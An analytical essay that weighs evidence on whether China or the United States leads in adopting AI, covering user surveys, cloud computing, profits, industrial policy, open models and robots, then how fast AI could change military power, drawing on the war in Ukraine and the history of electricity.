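MarTech's *China leads the world in generative AI use* reports that SAS and Coleman Parkes Research surveyed 1,600 people who make decisions about generative AI or data analytics. Companies that employ such people are more likely than most to use AI already. SAS had no reason to survey small shops and restaurants without such staff in either country.

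The sample was also small. South China Morning Post's *China leads world in generative AI adoption, underscoring country’s progress* mentions 16 countries and regions besides China, so an even split would give about 94 people in each. With samples of that size, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 12 points, so China's 18-point lead is probably real among the kind of people surveyed. EngineerIT's *China leads world in GenAI usage while US leads in full implementation* adds that 24% of American organisations and 19% of Chinese ones had fully implemented generative AI, but this five-point American lead could well be luck.

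The McKinsey figures probably describe respondents' own use of AI, not their organisations'. CSIS refers in one place to respondents who use AI and in another to "surveyed organizations", but its breakdown includes private use. In Greater China, 25% of respondents regularly used AI for work and 31% used it both at work and privately, for a total of 56%. The North American figures were 15% and 42%, for a total of 57%. "Greater China" also usually includes Taiwan, where Microsoft estimates that the share of AI users is nearly twice that of the mainland.

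By 2026, asking whether a large company uses AI had become almost pointless, because the answer was nearly always yes. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, found that 89% of organisations worldwide regularly use AI in at least one part of the business, up from 88% a year earlier. The *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (Deloitte and HKU, 2026) calls adoption "nearly universal" among businesses in mainland China and Hong Kong. Most of the firms in that survey have at least 1,000 employees, and 70% of respondents were chief executives or heads of technology.

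How far a company has got in using AI is a more useful measure. In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue said they were using AI agents at scale, up from 27% in 2025. At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22%. A country's large companies can therefore expand their use of AI quickly while the rest of its economy does not, and surveys of large companies will miss this.

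### A smaller share of a larger population

CSIS calculates from Microsoft's figures that about 58 million Americans and 150 million Chinese used AI in early 2025. A smaller share of people in China use AI, but CSIS's numbers imply that China has about 4.4 times as many people of working age, so it has 2.6 times as many users. With the same populations, the shares for early 2026 give 69 million American users and 160 million Chinese ones. The United States would have more users only if the Chinese share fell below about 7%.

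The share of people who use AI matters most for productivity. If AI made each user 10% more productive and users were otherwise typical workers, output would rise by 3.1% in the United States and 1.6% in China. In Ding's theory, sustained faster productivity growth decides the contest.

A country's total gain from AI depends partly on how many people use it. In the same example, China has 2.3 times as many users as the United States, so its total gain would be larger if its average user produced more than about 43% as much as an American one. Having more users also lets AI developers spread the cost of a model over more customers. In some work, such as the search for software vulnerabilities, the result also depends on how many skilled people have the tool.

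Neither number is a good guide to national power. The United States ranked 21st in Microsoft's table for early 2026, behind Spain and Hungary, which are much less powerful, while the United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) concludes from the American ranking that leadership in inventing AI does not by itself lead people to use it. Ding would agree, although he thinks the gap between invention and use is a bigger problem for China.

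### How many Chinese users Microsoft misses

Microsoft uses data from over a billion Windows devices and adjusts for the devices it doesn't see, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The estimate therefore relies on an assumption to count people who use AI only on a phone. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China, which makes the Chinese figure less certain than most. American AI services also face restrictions in China, so people there use Chinese products, and an American company is less likely to track those well.

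One of Microsoft's own results suggests that it misses many Chinese AI users. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had 89% of the Chinese market in late 2025. That is hard to believe, because much larger companies such as Alibaba and Tencent offer rival assistants. Microsoft may detect use of DeepSeek much better than use of the others.

In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft measured an increase of only 0.1 points in China, the smallest of any country in its table. The Wire China (2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent ran huge campaigns to attract users around the Chinese New Year, which fell in that quarter. They gave away cash, and Alibaba's Qwen placed so many bubble tea orders that it overwhelmed baristas and delivery drivers. It seems likely that the number of users grew somewhat, but Microsoft's estimate shows almost no growth.

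Microsoft accepts at least part of this criticism. In its report for the second quarter of 2026, it says it doesn't yet count every new AI service. It plans a wider count for the next edition and expects this to raise China's figure in particular, according to the Finnish site ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. The American share reached 33.0% in that quarter, according to 凤凰网's article on the same report, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). That article seems to repeat an old figure for the United Arab Emirates, for which Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) has a newer one, so its American figure also deserves some caution.

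If the American estimate for early 2026 is right, the two countries' shares would be equal only if Microsoft were missing almost half of China's users. An error that large is possible with this method.

The Wire China believes that Chinese adoption really is low. It reports that more than 90% of China's population is online, but the leading Chinese models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones. It attributes this to weak demand rather than a shortage of good Chinese products. Part of its evidence is Microsoft's estimate, so it is only a partly independent check. Comparing models' user numbers is also different from comparing adoption in each country, because American models can have users outside the US.

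### Use that leaves no trace

When a company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, its employees don't show up in the developer's user counts or in data on visits to AI services. These measures probably miss more use in China than in the United States, because many of the leading models in China are open-weight.

Some American companies use Chinese AI models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. CSIS points out that such cases count towards American adoption. That is the right way to count them when asking which economy benefits from AI, because Airbnb gets the better customer service, but it would be the wrong way to compare the two countries' AI industries.

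AI features inside other products can make estimates of the number of AI users too high or too low. Google has put its Gemini models into many of its products, and Chinese internet companies do the same with their own models. If a shopping app uses AI to answer a customer's question, the customer may not know it and would tell a survey that they don't use AI, but the app's owner may count them as an AI user.

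Most of these counts also give one-time and daily users equal weight. Under Microsoft's definition, a person who ordered one bubble tea through Qwen during a promotion and an engineer who uses a coding agent all day each count as one user.

The difference between occasional and heavy use of AI is growing. The share of people worldwide who use AI rose by about a fifth, from 15.1% in the first half of 2025 to 17.8% in early 2026. According to Microsoft, the number of code changes associated with AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, rose 28-fold from May 2025 to March 2026. Programming is an extreme case, and this figure is global. But a count of users would miss the change if a country handed far more of its work to AI while its number of users stayed stable.

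### Cloud computing

The largest American lead is in cloud computing, the renting of computing power and software over the internet. In 2018, American firms used it at more than double the Chinese rate. In 2013, only 5% of China's small and medium-sized enterprises used cloud hosting, according to Ding. He partly blames internet censorship and government rules on where companies may store data, which made it hard for small businesses to use foreign cloud services or even reach files on servers abroad.

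A firm that already uses the cloud can rent a model there without buying any chips, while one that keeps its records on an old office computer has more to do first. Ding also cites a 2020 report that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized enterprises had begun using data-based predictions to improve their business.

This evidence is now six to thirteen years old. CSIS still describes Chinese cloud adoption as relatively low and says that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have more than half of the global cloud market. But market share measures who sells cloud services rather than who uses them. When a German firm rents from Amazon, it adds to the American companies' share without making any American firm more productive.

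A Chinese company can also avoid the cloud by running an open-weight model on its own machines. A state-owned bank can afford that, but a workshop with 20 employees probably can't. If China still has a diffusion deficit, a likely place to find it is among small firms, which are largely absent from the surveys in which China does well.

### Profits from AI

Joe Ngai, who runs McKinsey's business in Greater China, says Chinese companies are the most active adopters of AI but have trouble turning its use into business results. In Caixin's *McKinsey’s China Chief Explains Why Some Businesses Haven’t Reaped the Benefits* (2026), he says about 40% of companies worldwide get a financial return from AI. For most of those, AI contributes less than 5% of profits before interest and tax.

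Other countries have the same problem. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents worldwide attributed any profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier, even though more companies were using it at scale. Among respondents who used AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive. PwC (2026) surveyed 1,217 companies around the world and found that a small group captures most of the value and that many heavy users can't yet measure a return.

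One result in the McKinsey survey supports Ding's account of the electric factory. About 6% of respondents said AI had brought a significant benefit and contributed at least 5% of profits. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. That doesn't prove that redesign caused the profits, because a well-run company may be good at both. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in this result, because it sells advice on how to redesign a company.

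Profits may be a particularly poor measure of AI's benefits in China, where competition can be fierce enough to make firms pass any savings on to customers. According to CSIS, the total profits of Chinese electric-car makers fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024, a period of heavy subsidies and intense competition. If AI cut every carmaker's costs by the same amount, prices might fall while profits stayed the same. A survey about profits would then show no benefit, even though the economy had become more productive. It would be better to compare output per hour at similar Chinese and American firms before and after they adopt AI.

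### Does either country have a measured lead?

China almost certainly has more AI users than the US. This conclusion rests on Microsoft's estimate, but the most likely error in that estimate is that it missed some Chinese users, and correcting it would only increase the Chinese total.

By one measure, a larger share of people use AI in the United States than in China, but the measure's publisher expects to revise it in China's favour. The United States was far ahead in cloud computing in 2018. The company surveys don't establish that either country leads, and there is too little evidence on profits to rank them.

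The present figures give little support to Anthropic's second scenario, in which China has put AI to use faster than the United States by 2028, though it could still come true. They don't contradict Qian's argument that people who see a Chinese advantage in AI often mistake ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole country. But they don't settle the question in Ding's favour, because the best recent evidence for his side may leave out a large share of China's users.

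Microsoft's next edition could easily mislead readers about how fast China is adopting AI. If the Chinese share rises from 16% to 25%, for example, most of the increase might come from people who were already using AI but whom Microsoft had not previously counted. A fair comparison would require recalculating the earlier quarters with the wider list of services.

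## Why China might get more out of AI, and the reasons for doubt

Anthropic's second scenario requires China to overtake the United States in using AI by 2028. The surveys don't show that this has happened, but people who expect it point to advantages that may need time to take effect: a government that can push adoption, the world's largest manufacturing sector, cheap open-weight models, plentiful electricity and a public that likes AI.

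### The AI+ Initiative

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out its plan for AI adoption in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, published on 26 August 2025. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

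American accounts sometimes overstate these targets. Singer's *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025) presents a target for devices and agents as one for the whole economy. The State Council's examples of smart devices include phones, cars, home appliances and wearables, so buying a new phone might count towards the target. The Council doesn't specify whether the rate is a share of people, firms or devices, and USSC, a research centre in Sydney, found no guidance on how officials will measure it.

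The numbers in such plans may matter less than the signal the plans send to officials. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, describes the process as "call and response". Beijing declares a technology a priority, and officials compete to act on it because they expect faster promotion. After the national AI plan of 2017, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund, and a university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI. Sheehan, who closely followed that campaign and the earlier Internet+ campaign, thinks both had a real effect, although many of the projects were wasteful.

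Ministries have responded to AI+ in the same way, with plans for their own sectors. The National Development and Reform Commission's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025) applies it to energy, and the *“AI + Education” Action Plan*, translated by CSET, applies it to education. In MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), the industry ministry and seven other agencies set targets for 2027 that are at least countable: 1,000 industrial agents, 500 typical uses, 100 high-quality datasets and 1,000 companies that serve as examples. They also encourage local governments to give firms vouchers for compute and models, and ask large state-owned companies to experiment first.

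Local governments have promised even more than Beijing. Chongqing, a municipality of more than 30 million people, promised to pass 70% in 2026 and 80% in 2027, in 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) (roughly, "Action plan to promote AI+"). Its plan for the rest of the decade, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), followed seven months later. That plan sets a target of 90% for 2030 but leaves the 2025 figure blank. Chongqing therefore had five months to pass 70% on a measure for which it had published no starting value, and it had not yet built the system to monitor it. Only two of the plan's 13 indicators are binding, and both concern content control: the share of illegal information in training data, and the share of model output that is acceptable.

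The plan gives actual figures for 2025, including 392 AI companies, 85 high-quality datasets and 30 "comprehensive" AI projects. These figures show official activity but not higher productivity. National user numbers don't show higher productivity either. Taipei Times (2025) cites an official count of 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, more than double the number six months earlier and over three times Microsoft's estimate. Whichever count is right, the increase came before the State Council published its plan, and DeepSeek's sudden popularity is a more likely cause.

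Patents provide better evidence that Chinese institutions can spread a technology. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which covers patents granted up to 2023, found that AI invention spread to new cities much faster in China. Chinese private firms were also more likely to cite patents from universities and state-owned firms than from other private firms, while American university patents were cited mostly by other academics. This counts against Ding, whose evidence for a diffusion deficit includes weak links between Chinese universities and companies. But patents measure invention rather than use, and a city with many AI inventors may have few AI users.

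### Can the government pay for it?

AI+ may lack the ample funding that Internet+ had. Government revenue fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, according to Sheehan, and some local governments have struggled to pay their staff. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Singer reports that venture funding for AI start-ups then dropped by nearly half in early 2025, whereas Sheehan's data suggest that investment that year would roughly match 2024's. Even on Sheehan's figures, Chinese AI companies had raised under $6 billion by early September, compared with around $100 billion in the rest of the world.

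AI is also harder to adopt than the apps of the Internet+ years, which let a restaurant take orders and payments without reorganising anything. Beijing can most easily mobilise state-owned companies, which are not known for technical skill. They rushed to adopt DeepSeek in 2025, but an issue of ChinAI described the result as "shallow, narrow, and slow". Experts cited by Jamestown, an American research foundation, likewise call current AI+ projects superficial.

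The government can still help without spending much by making failure less risky for the people who try AI. The manager of a state hospital has little reason to try it if a mistake could end his career. The State Council calls for rules that tolerate trial and error, and if local officials follow them, cautious institutions may start sooner. So far, Beijing has shown that it can get officials to write plans and start projects, but nobody has yet shown that AI+ has produced sustained growth in output per worker, the test of success Arcesati proposes in *China's next five-year bet on AI*.

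### The two loops

Another argument for a Chinese advantage, which relies less on subsidies, is that open models and factories reinforce each other. Luong (2026) makes this argument in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

In the digital loop, a developer publishes a model, other people adapt it to new tasks, and later developers build on their versions. By the end of 2025, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. The factory loop starts with one of these models:

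1. A factory takes a small open model and trains it further on pictures of its own products, so that it can spot defects.
2. The model runs on modest hardware beside the production line, without the most advanced chips.
3. Cameras and machines record data that nobody could collect from the internet.
4. Engineers use the data to improve the model, give it harder tasks and collect more data.

If this works, American export controls don't affect much of the competition, because they mainly restrict the chips used to train frontier models. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can do most of the routine work of AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost.

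The evidence for the factory loop is thin. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved just over 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year, roughly the salary of one American engineer. Luong doesn't show the other half of the loop, in which the factory's data improves a model that other factories then use.

This loop might not work, because a factory that runs an open-weight model on its own machines sends the developer no data unless it chooses to, and manufacturers tend to regard such data as trade secrets. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data remained "fragmented and scattered". MIIT has a campaign to get manufacturers to turn their data into usable datasets, which suggests that the loop is not yet working well.

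The loop is more plausible inside a single company. A manufacturer with 50 plants can pool its own data, and a robot maker can learn from the machines it operates. This could matter a lot in robotics, because the internet contains little data on how much force it takes to plug in a cable.

### Two million robots

China has more factories in which to try using AI. It had about 2.03 million industrial robots in 2024, about five times the 394,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But China also has 4.4 times as many people of working age, so it has only about 17% more robots per working-age person.

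The federation's count doesn't show how many of these robots use modern AI. It classifies a machine as a robot based on how it moves and whether its owner can reprogram it, so a robot that repeats the same weld all day counts as much as one that learns. The share that uses modern AI is probably small. In January 2026, MIIT still listed putting AI agents into industrial robots and building trial sites for humanoid robots as work to be done. The robot stock is better evidence that Chinese manufacturers readily buy automation and know how to maintain it, which should help them adopt AI later.

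### Cheap open models at home

Chinese models are cheap as well as open. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the two had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. The price difference matters most for simple tasks done in large volumes, such as translating millions of product descriptions, and less for a hospital, which will spend far more on integration than on tokens.

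Cheap open models don't give China much of an advantage over the United States, because American firms can download them too. They mainly make up for Chinese firms' limited access to American models, while American firms can use either.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* has the most detailed data on who takes up open models. It tracks how often programmers on GitHub fork a project, which means making their own copy of it. Programmers in China and the United States forked the main models at similar rates just after release, but those in China kept forking them for longer. Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in China and 0.012 in the United States around four American policy events, mostly new chip controls.

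These figures are weaker than they look. The researchers inferred a programmer's country from the time of day, assigning the first 18 hours to China and the last six to the United States. If the times are in UTC, as is usual for GitHub data, "China" includes the whole European working day. The two increases also differ by only about one fork per project every eight weeks.

The evidence on scientists is better, because it uses the institutions named on their papers. Chinese and American scientists mention Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Company researchers in both countries also mention them, with a modest preference for models from their own country. American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. The researchers behind these figures suspect that legal caution keeps the Chinese names out. Another reason may be that patent offices usually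 publish applications about 18 months after filing. None of this measures use directly, because people can fork or mention a model they hardly use.

### Foreign users

Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face in August 2025, according to Luong, and accounted for seven of the ten most downloaded models late that year. But that August, 93% of visits to the websites of leading language models went to American ones, according to RAND. The two results are compatible because programmers download models, while most other people use them through a website.

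Foreign use of Chinese models brings China more influence than wealth, since a foreign firm that downloads Qwen pays Alibaba nothing. China benefits if engineers abroad improve its models or build enough tools around them to make later Chinese products easier to sell. Neither would directly make Chinese factories more efficient.

### Electricity

Cheap power helps China run more data centres. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, but electricity is a small part of the cost of owning and running an AI chip. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $980 a year, while the chip costs $6,000 a year. Halving the price of power reduces the total by 7%. If a Chinese chip needs twice as much power for the same work, the saving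 disappears.

Cheap electricity can therefore make inefficient chips affordable to run, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. Data centres in the subsidised regions were using only 20–30% of their capacity in 2025, even though Chinese developers were renting chips abroad. Cheap power evidently attracted data centres faster than it attracted customers. Chongqing plans better links to data centres in Xinjiang, which might put some of the idle capacity to use.

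China's advantage would grow if American companies had enough chips but had to wait years for grid connections. China could then add data centres whenever it got more chips, while some American chips sat in warehouses.

### Public attitudes

Chinese people are much more optimistic about AI than Americans. In an Ipsos survey reported in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, so the true difference may be smaller.

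Optimism about AI can persuade people to try a chatbot and make it easier for a city to allow driverless taxis, but it can't connect a model to a hospital's records. It also doesn't seem to determine how many people use AI, since Americans are less optimistic than Chinese people but use it more, by Microsoft's estimate.

It may not last, either. Taxi drivers in Wuhan have protested against Baidu's driverless taxis, and the State Council tells officials to assess AI's risks to employment. Youth unemployment was above 17% when Singer wrote, so Beijing had good reason to worry about automating too many jobs at once.

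### American money and thin Chinese profits

American companies can afford far more computing power. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies. Bank of America estimated Chinese spending at up to $98 billion, which is still less than a third of the American total. For 2026, Bloomberg expected the four American companies to invest over $400 billion and Chinese investment not to grow. By the spring, the American companies were planning to spend about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

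Much of this money pays for serving customers. An agent that works for hours needs far more computing power than a chatbot that answers one question, so a country short of chips will have to ration agents before chatbots. American firms can also start using AI more easily because so many already use cloud software.

Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, which is one reason Chinese developers charge so little. Low prices help users in the short run. But Sheehan expects AI integration to require either skilled staff in each company or many specialised start-ups, and start-ups can't survive if customers won't pay. Arcesati notes that many Chinese AI companies are struggling to make a profit. Investors are still backing them, though. MiniMax raised $619 million in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day.

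### Sector by sector

Manufacturing gives China its best chance of getting more out of AI than the United States. China has the most factories, has experience with automation, and has less need for frontier models in this sector. Manufacturing is also roughly a quarter of China's economy and a tenth of America's. If AI made factories 10% more productive in both countries, national output would rise by about 2.5% in China and 1% in the United States.

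The United States is better placed in software, finance and other office work. These industries already use the cloud, pay for software and benefit most from the best models. They also make up a larger share of the American economy than of China's, so the same percentage gain in their productivity would raise total output more in the United States.

In consumer services, China could well be level with the US or ahead, because companies such as Alibaba and Tencent can add AI to apps that hundreds of millions of people already use. But using chatbots to sell more consumer goods, such as bubble tea, adds little to national power.

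Chinese police and local governments may adopt AI faster than American ones because they face fewer legal obstacles. Chongqing's plan includes risk analysis of "key persons" and AI for handling petitions. This is the strongest support for Anthropic's fear of automated repression, but such adoption would give Beijing more control over its own people without necessarily making the economy richer.

Healthcare will probably adopt AI slowly in both countries. Chongqing plans 30 AI "hospitals of the future", a modest number for a place with more people than Australia. Scientists in both countries use each other's open models, so any American advantage in science is likely to come from computing power and the best closed models.

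The timing is a problem for Anthropic's second scenario. The United States is stronger in office work, which can change quickly because suppliers can update software overnight. China's best opportunity is in factories, which replace their equipment over many years. A Chinese advantage there is quite possible, but it would more likely appear in the 2030s than by 2028.

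## Military and cyber use: weeks or decades

A Chinese advantage in factories would probably take until the 2030s to appear, but Anthropic expects AI to change the military balance much sooner. Anthropic writes that when a model gains a new ability in autonomous targeting, swarm coordination or the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the government that controls it "can put it onto the field in weeks, not years". Ding thinks the main effects on national power may be a decade or more away. Both could be right, because an army can give a new tool to one unit within weeks and still take decades to reorganise around it. Hacking is the exception, because one unit may be able to affect national power without a wider reorganisation.

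### What the war in Ukraine supports

Ding says in a ChinAI footnote that Anthropic bases its claim on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of research, development, testing and evaluation has shrunk to weeks. Other observers describe similar speeds. According to The Strategist, new battlefield technology stayed in service for about seven months in 2022, three to four months in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert whom CEPA cites, found that both sides were developing new drones and defences against them on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA that a few months was typical.

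Drones in the Ukraine war are changing quickly, but much of the change is in hardware. Some Ukrainian and Russian drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which protects them from radio jamming. *Speed and Risk* (2026) describes a technician in central Ukraine who fits a drone's electronics into the hollow core of the cable spool, a space that the Russians fill with explosives. This has little to do with how soon an army can use a new AI model. Ding adds that there is a lot of evidence that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

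Ukraine uses some AI at the front. Wagstaff (2023) reports in *New Model Army* that in September 2023 Ukraine approved the Saker Scout, a drone that can detect camouflaged targets people often miss. But Wagstaff adds that military planners learned from the pace of drone development that AI requires data, knowledge of both sides, and thorough testing.

The Strategist's figures also measure how long a technology stayed in use, not how long it took to develop. If an army replaces its equipment after six weeks, it's probably because the enemy has learned to counter it or something better has become available. A new capability then gives its owner an advantage for only a few weeks. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the current phase of the war as marked more by intense technological competition than by territorial gains, so several years of very fast innovation have evidently not given either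 side a decisive advantage. The war in Ukraine therefore supports Anthropic's claim about speed, but it is poor evidence that speed changes the balance of power.

The Ukrainian system would also be hard to copy in peacetime, when an army can't test drones against an enemy and has less reason to accept the risk of failure. Private companies in Ukraine develop drones with their own money, and the armed forces first see a drone as a working prototype, according to CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*. Units can buy some drones themselves. CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* describes a government that mainly simplifies procurement and helps companies test their products quickly, often in battle.

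Russia's more centralised system has also adapted quickly, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so a country doesn't need hundreds of independent firms and volunteer groups to adapt fast. This partly supports Anthropic's worry about China, at least after a war has begun.

### From a model to a military effect

After a developer finishes a model, an army still has to buy it, give it access to military data, test it, connect it to existing equipment and train people to use it. It may also have to change its doctrine (its agreed methods of fighting) and decide who is responsible when the model makes a mistake. The work involved varies greatly:

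| | Software tool for intelligence analysts | Drone swarm | Logistics system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | A licence, or a download if the model is open-weight | Large numbers of drones, batteries and radios | Software for many depots and units |
| Data | Reports that the analysts already have | Images and signals from realistic conditions, including jamming | Stock and repair records, often in incompatible formats |
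| Testing | Comparison with the analysts' own work | Flight trials, with a risk of attacks on the wrong target | Trials at a few bases |
| Integration | Little, if the tool can run on secure computers | The model has to run on the drones or communicate with them | Connections to many old databases |
| Training, doctrine and organisation | Short courses and new rules for checking answers | New tactics and rules on who authorises an attack | New routines for suppliers, depots and front-line units |
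| Plausible time to first use | Weeks | Years, or weeks if the drones are already in service | Months |
| Plausible time to use across the force | A few years | Many years | A decade or more |

The times in the last two rows are rough guesses, but the second-last row separates introducing a drone swarm, which can take years, from updating its software, which can take only weeks. Anthropic doesn't make this distinction. A country that already has thousands of suitable drones can install a better model soon after it appears, whereas one without drones would have to acquire them first, even if it had the world's best model. For this use, a six-month lead in models could easily matter less than a head start in building the drones.

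In his Senate testimony, Ding said that a military may be among the first to field an advanced system and still be much worse at adopting it throughout its branches and subunits. "Onto the field in weeks" describes initial fielding. A change in the balance of power usually requires wide adoption too, unless a few copies of the new system are enough to win.

### How armed forces adopted electricity

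The best historical study on Ding's side is Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of power* (2023). It argues that a general-purpose technology affects armed forces much as it affects an economy, after a long delay and through both many separate uses and higher industrial production. Its main case is electricity from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War.

Electricity changed armies and navies through searchlights, telephones, radio, and instruments that helped ships aim their guns at long range. British radio intelligence tracked German submarines in the First World War, and many people later judged it the most important factor in defeating them. Experts and journalists had mostly expected electric weapons. A 1911 magazine article predicted that by 1950 "darting, invisible, all-penetrating currents of electricity" would blow up enemy ammunition stores. If AI follows this pattern, its effects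 on communications, intelligence and logistics will matter more than the drone swarms that worry Anthropic.

Even the leading militaries did not adopt the key electrical innovations widely until just before the First World War. The US Navy could have begun to use radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board. The armed forces also struggled to keep skilled people. Before the war, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

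Ding and Dafoe then compare Britain and Russia to find out why some militaries did better. Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904, and had good electric mines. But it had a weak electrical industry, too few engineers, and no leading electrical companies of its own. When the war cut off imports, Russian factories could not make the missing parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

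General poverty or a conservative officer corps might explain this failure equally well, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few civilian uses. Russia nearly kept up in submarines. British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels in the Baltic, and Russia's *Bars* class sank eight in 1916–17. This suggests that Russia's specific weakness in electricity mattered. Russia had enough specialists to run a few submarines but too few to electrify a whole army.

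### What electricity implies for AI

Ding and Dafoe suggest, by analogy with electricity, that the full military effects of AI may not arrive until around the 2050s. They think even the forecasts of ten to twenty years common in the articles they criticise are much too short. But they acknowledge that a single historical case is limited evidence, and that some AI systems, unlike electricity, can act on their own. Ding has more recently estimated ten years or more, which allows for an earlier date.

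The delay may also depend on whether the military is at war. American naval officers could resist radio for 15 years partly because they weren't losing ships in combat, whereas commanders in Ukraine who refuse a useful drone lose soldiers within a week.

The submarine comparison supports Anthropic's argument more than Ding and Dafoe intended. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. Even a country with a weak industrial base could use submarines well, because it needed only a narrow group of specialists. Anthropic's examples (targeting, vulnerability discovery and swarms) are also specific capabilities, and an army could acquire one or two of them without transforming itself. Russia's jamming and mines show that an army can do this with a general-purpose technology too. Thirteen years is much longer than weeks, but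 a navy has to build each submarine, while it can copy software almost for free.

Electricity also strengthened armed forces indirectly by raising industrial production, which may matter most in a long war. American factories, reorganised around electric power, produced more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Ding and Dafoe expect AI in manufacturing to affect military readiness similarly. That expectation is in tension with Ding's confidence about China. If China gets more out of AI in its factories than the United States does, as seems possible, the theory implies a Chinese military advantage, though not until well after 2028.

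Not everyone agrees that armed forces with weak civilian industries will fall behind. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), also compared AI to electricity, but he thought commercially driven AI might spread quickly to militaries around the world and narrow the gap between the United States and China. He added that computing costs could keep the most advanced uses out of reach of poorer countries. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying one generator does not electrify an army. Their reply is persuasive for logistics and communications, but Horowitz's view seems more plausible for software that a small team can run on its own, particularly now that Chinese developers publish the weights of models only months behind the frontier.

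### Civil-military integration in China and the United States

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), already buy commercial AI. Anthropic writes that they are procuring DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. PLA strategists hope to catch up with the US military and eventually surpass it through what they call "intelligentization".

This is evidence of interest, and perhaps of quick purchasing, but a purchase does not show that the swarm works or that many units have it. This evidence also partly undermines the argument for a longer American lead. DeepSeek's models are months behind the frontier, and some of their weights are free to download. If they are good enough for the PLA's purposes, American restrictions on the next generation of models will not prevent those uses.

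Anthropic fears fast Chinese fielding partly because it believes the Chinese state can easily direct private technology to military ends. Beijing has long pursued this under the name military-civil fusion. Tobin, Goldman and Kurata (2024), in *Beyond Fusion*, date the phrase to 2007, when China's leader Hu Jintao used it and few Americans paid attention. More recently, according to *The Staged Death of China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, Beijing stopped using the term because it irritated Washington, but continued the policy.

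Ding argues that China is worse than the United States at linking civilian and military industry. In May 2026 he quoted a paper, then forthcoming in the journal *Security Studies*, that scores countries on four channels between the two. By this measure, China "lags significantly behind the U.S." in sharing technologies, facilities and personnel. He adds in ChinAI that the US military probably leads the world in using private companies to adopt cloud computing.

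The finding fits the history of electricity, in which close ties to civilian industry helped Britain. But the post omits the scores and the years they cover, and Ding's other evidence on Chinese adoption is mostly from before ChatGPT. Another limitation is that the measure is about efficiency, and a government that wastes half its money can still field a new weapon quickly if it considers the weapon important enough.

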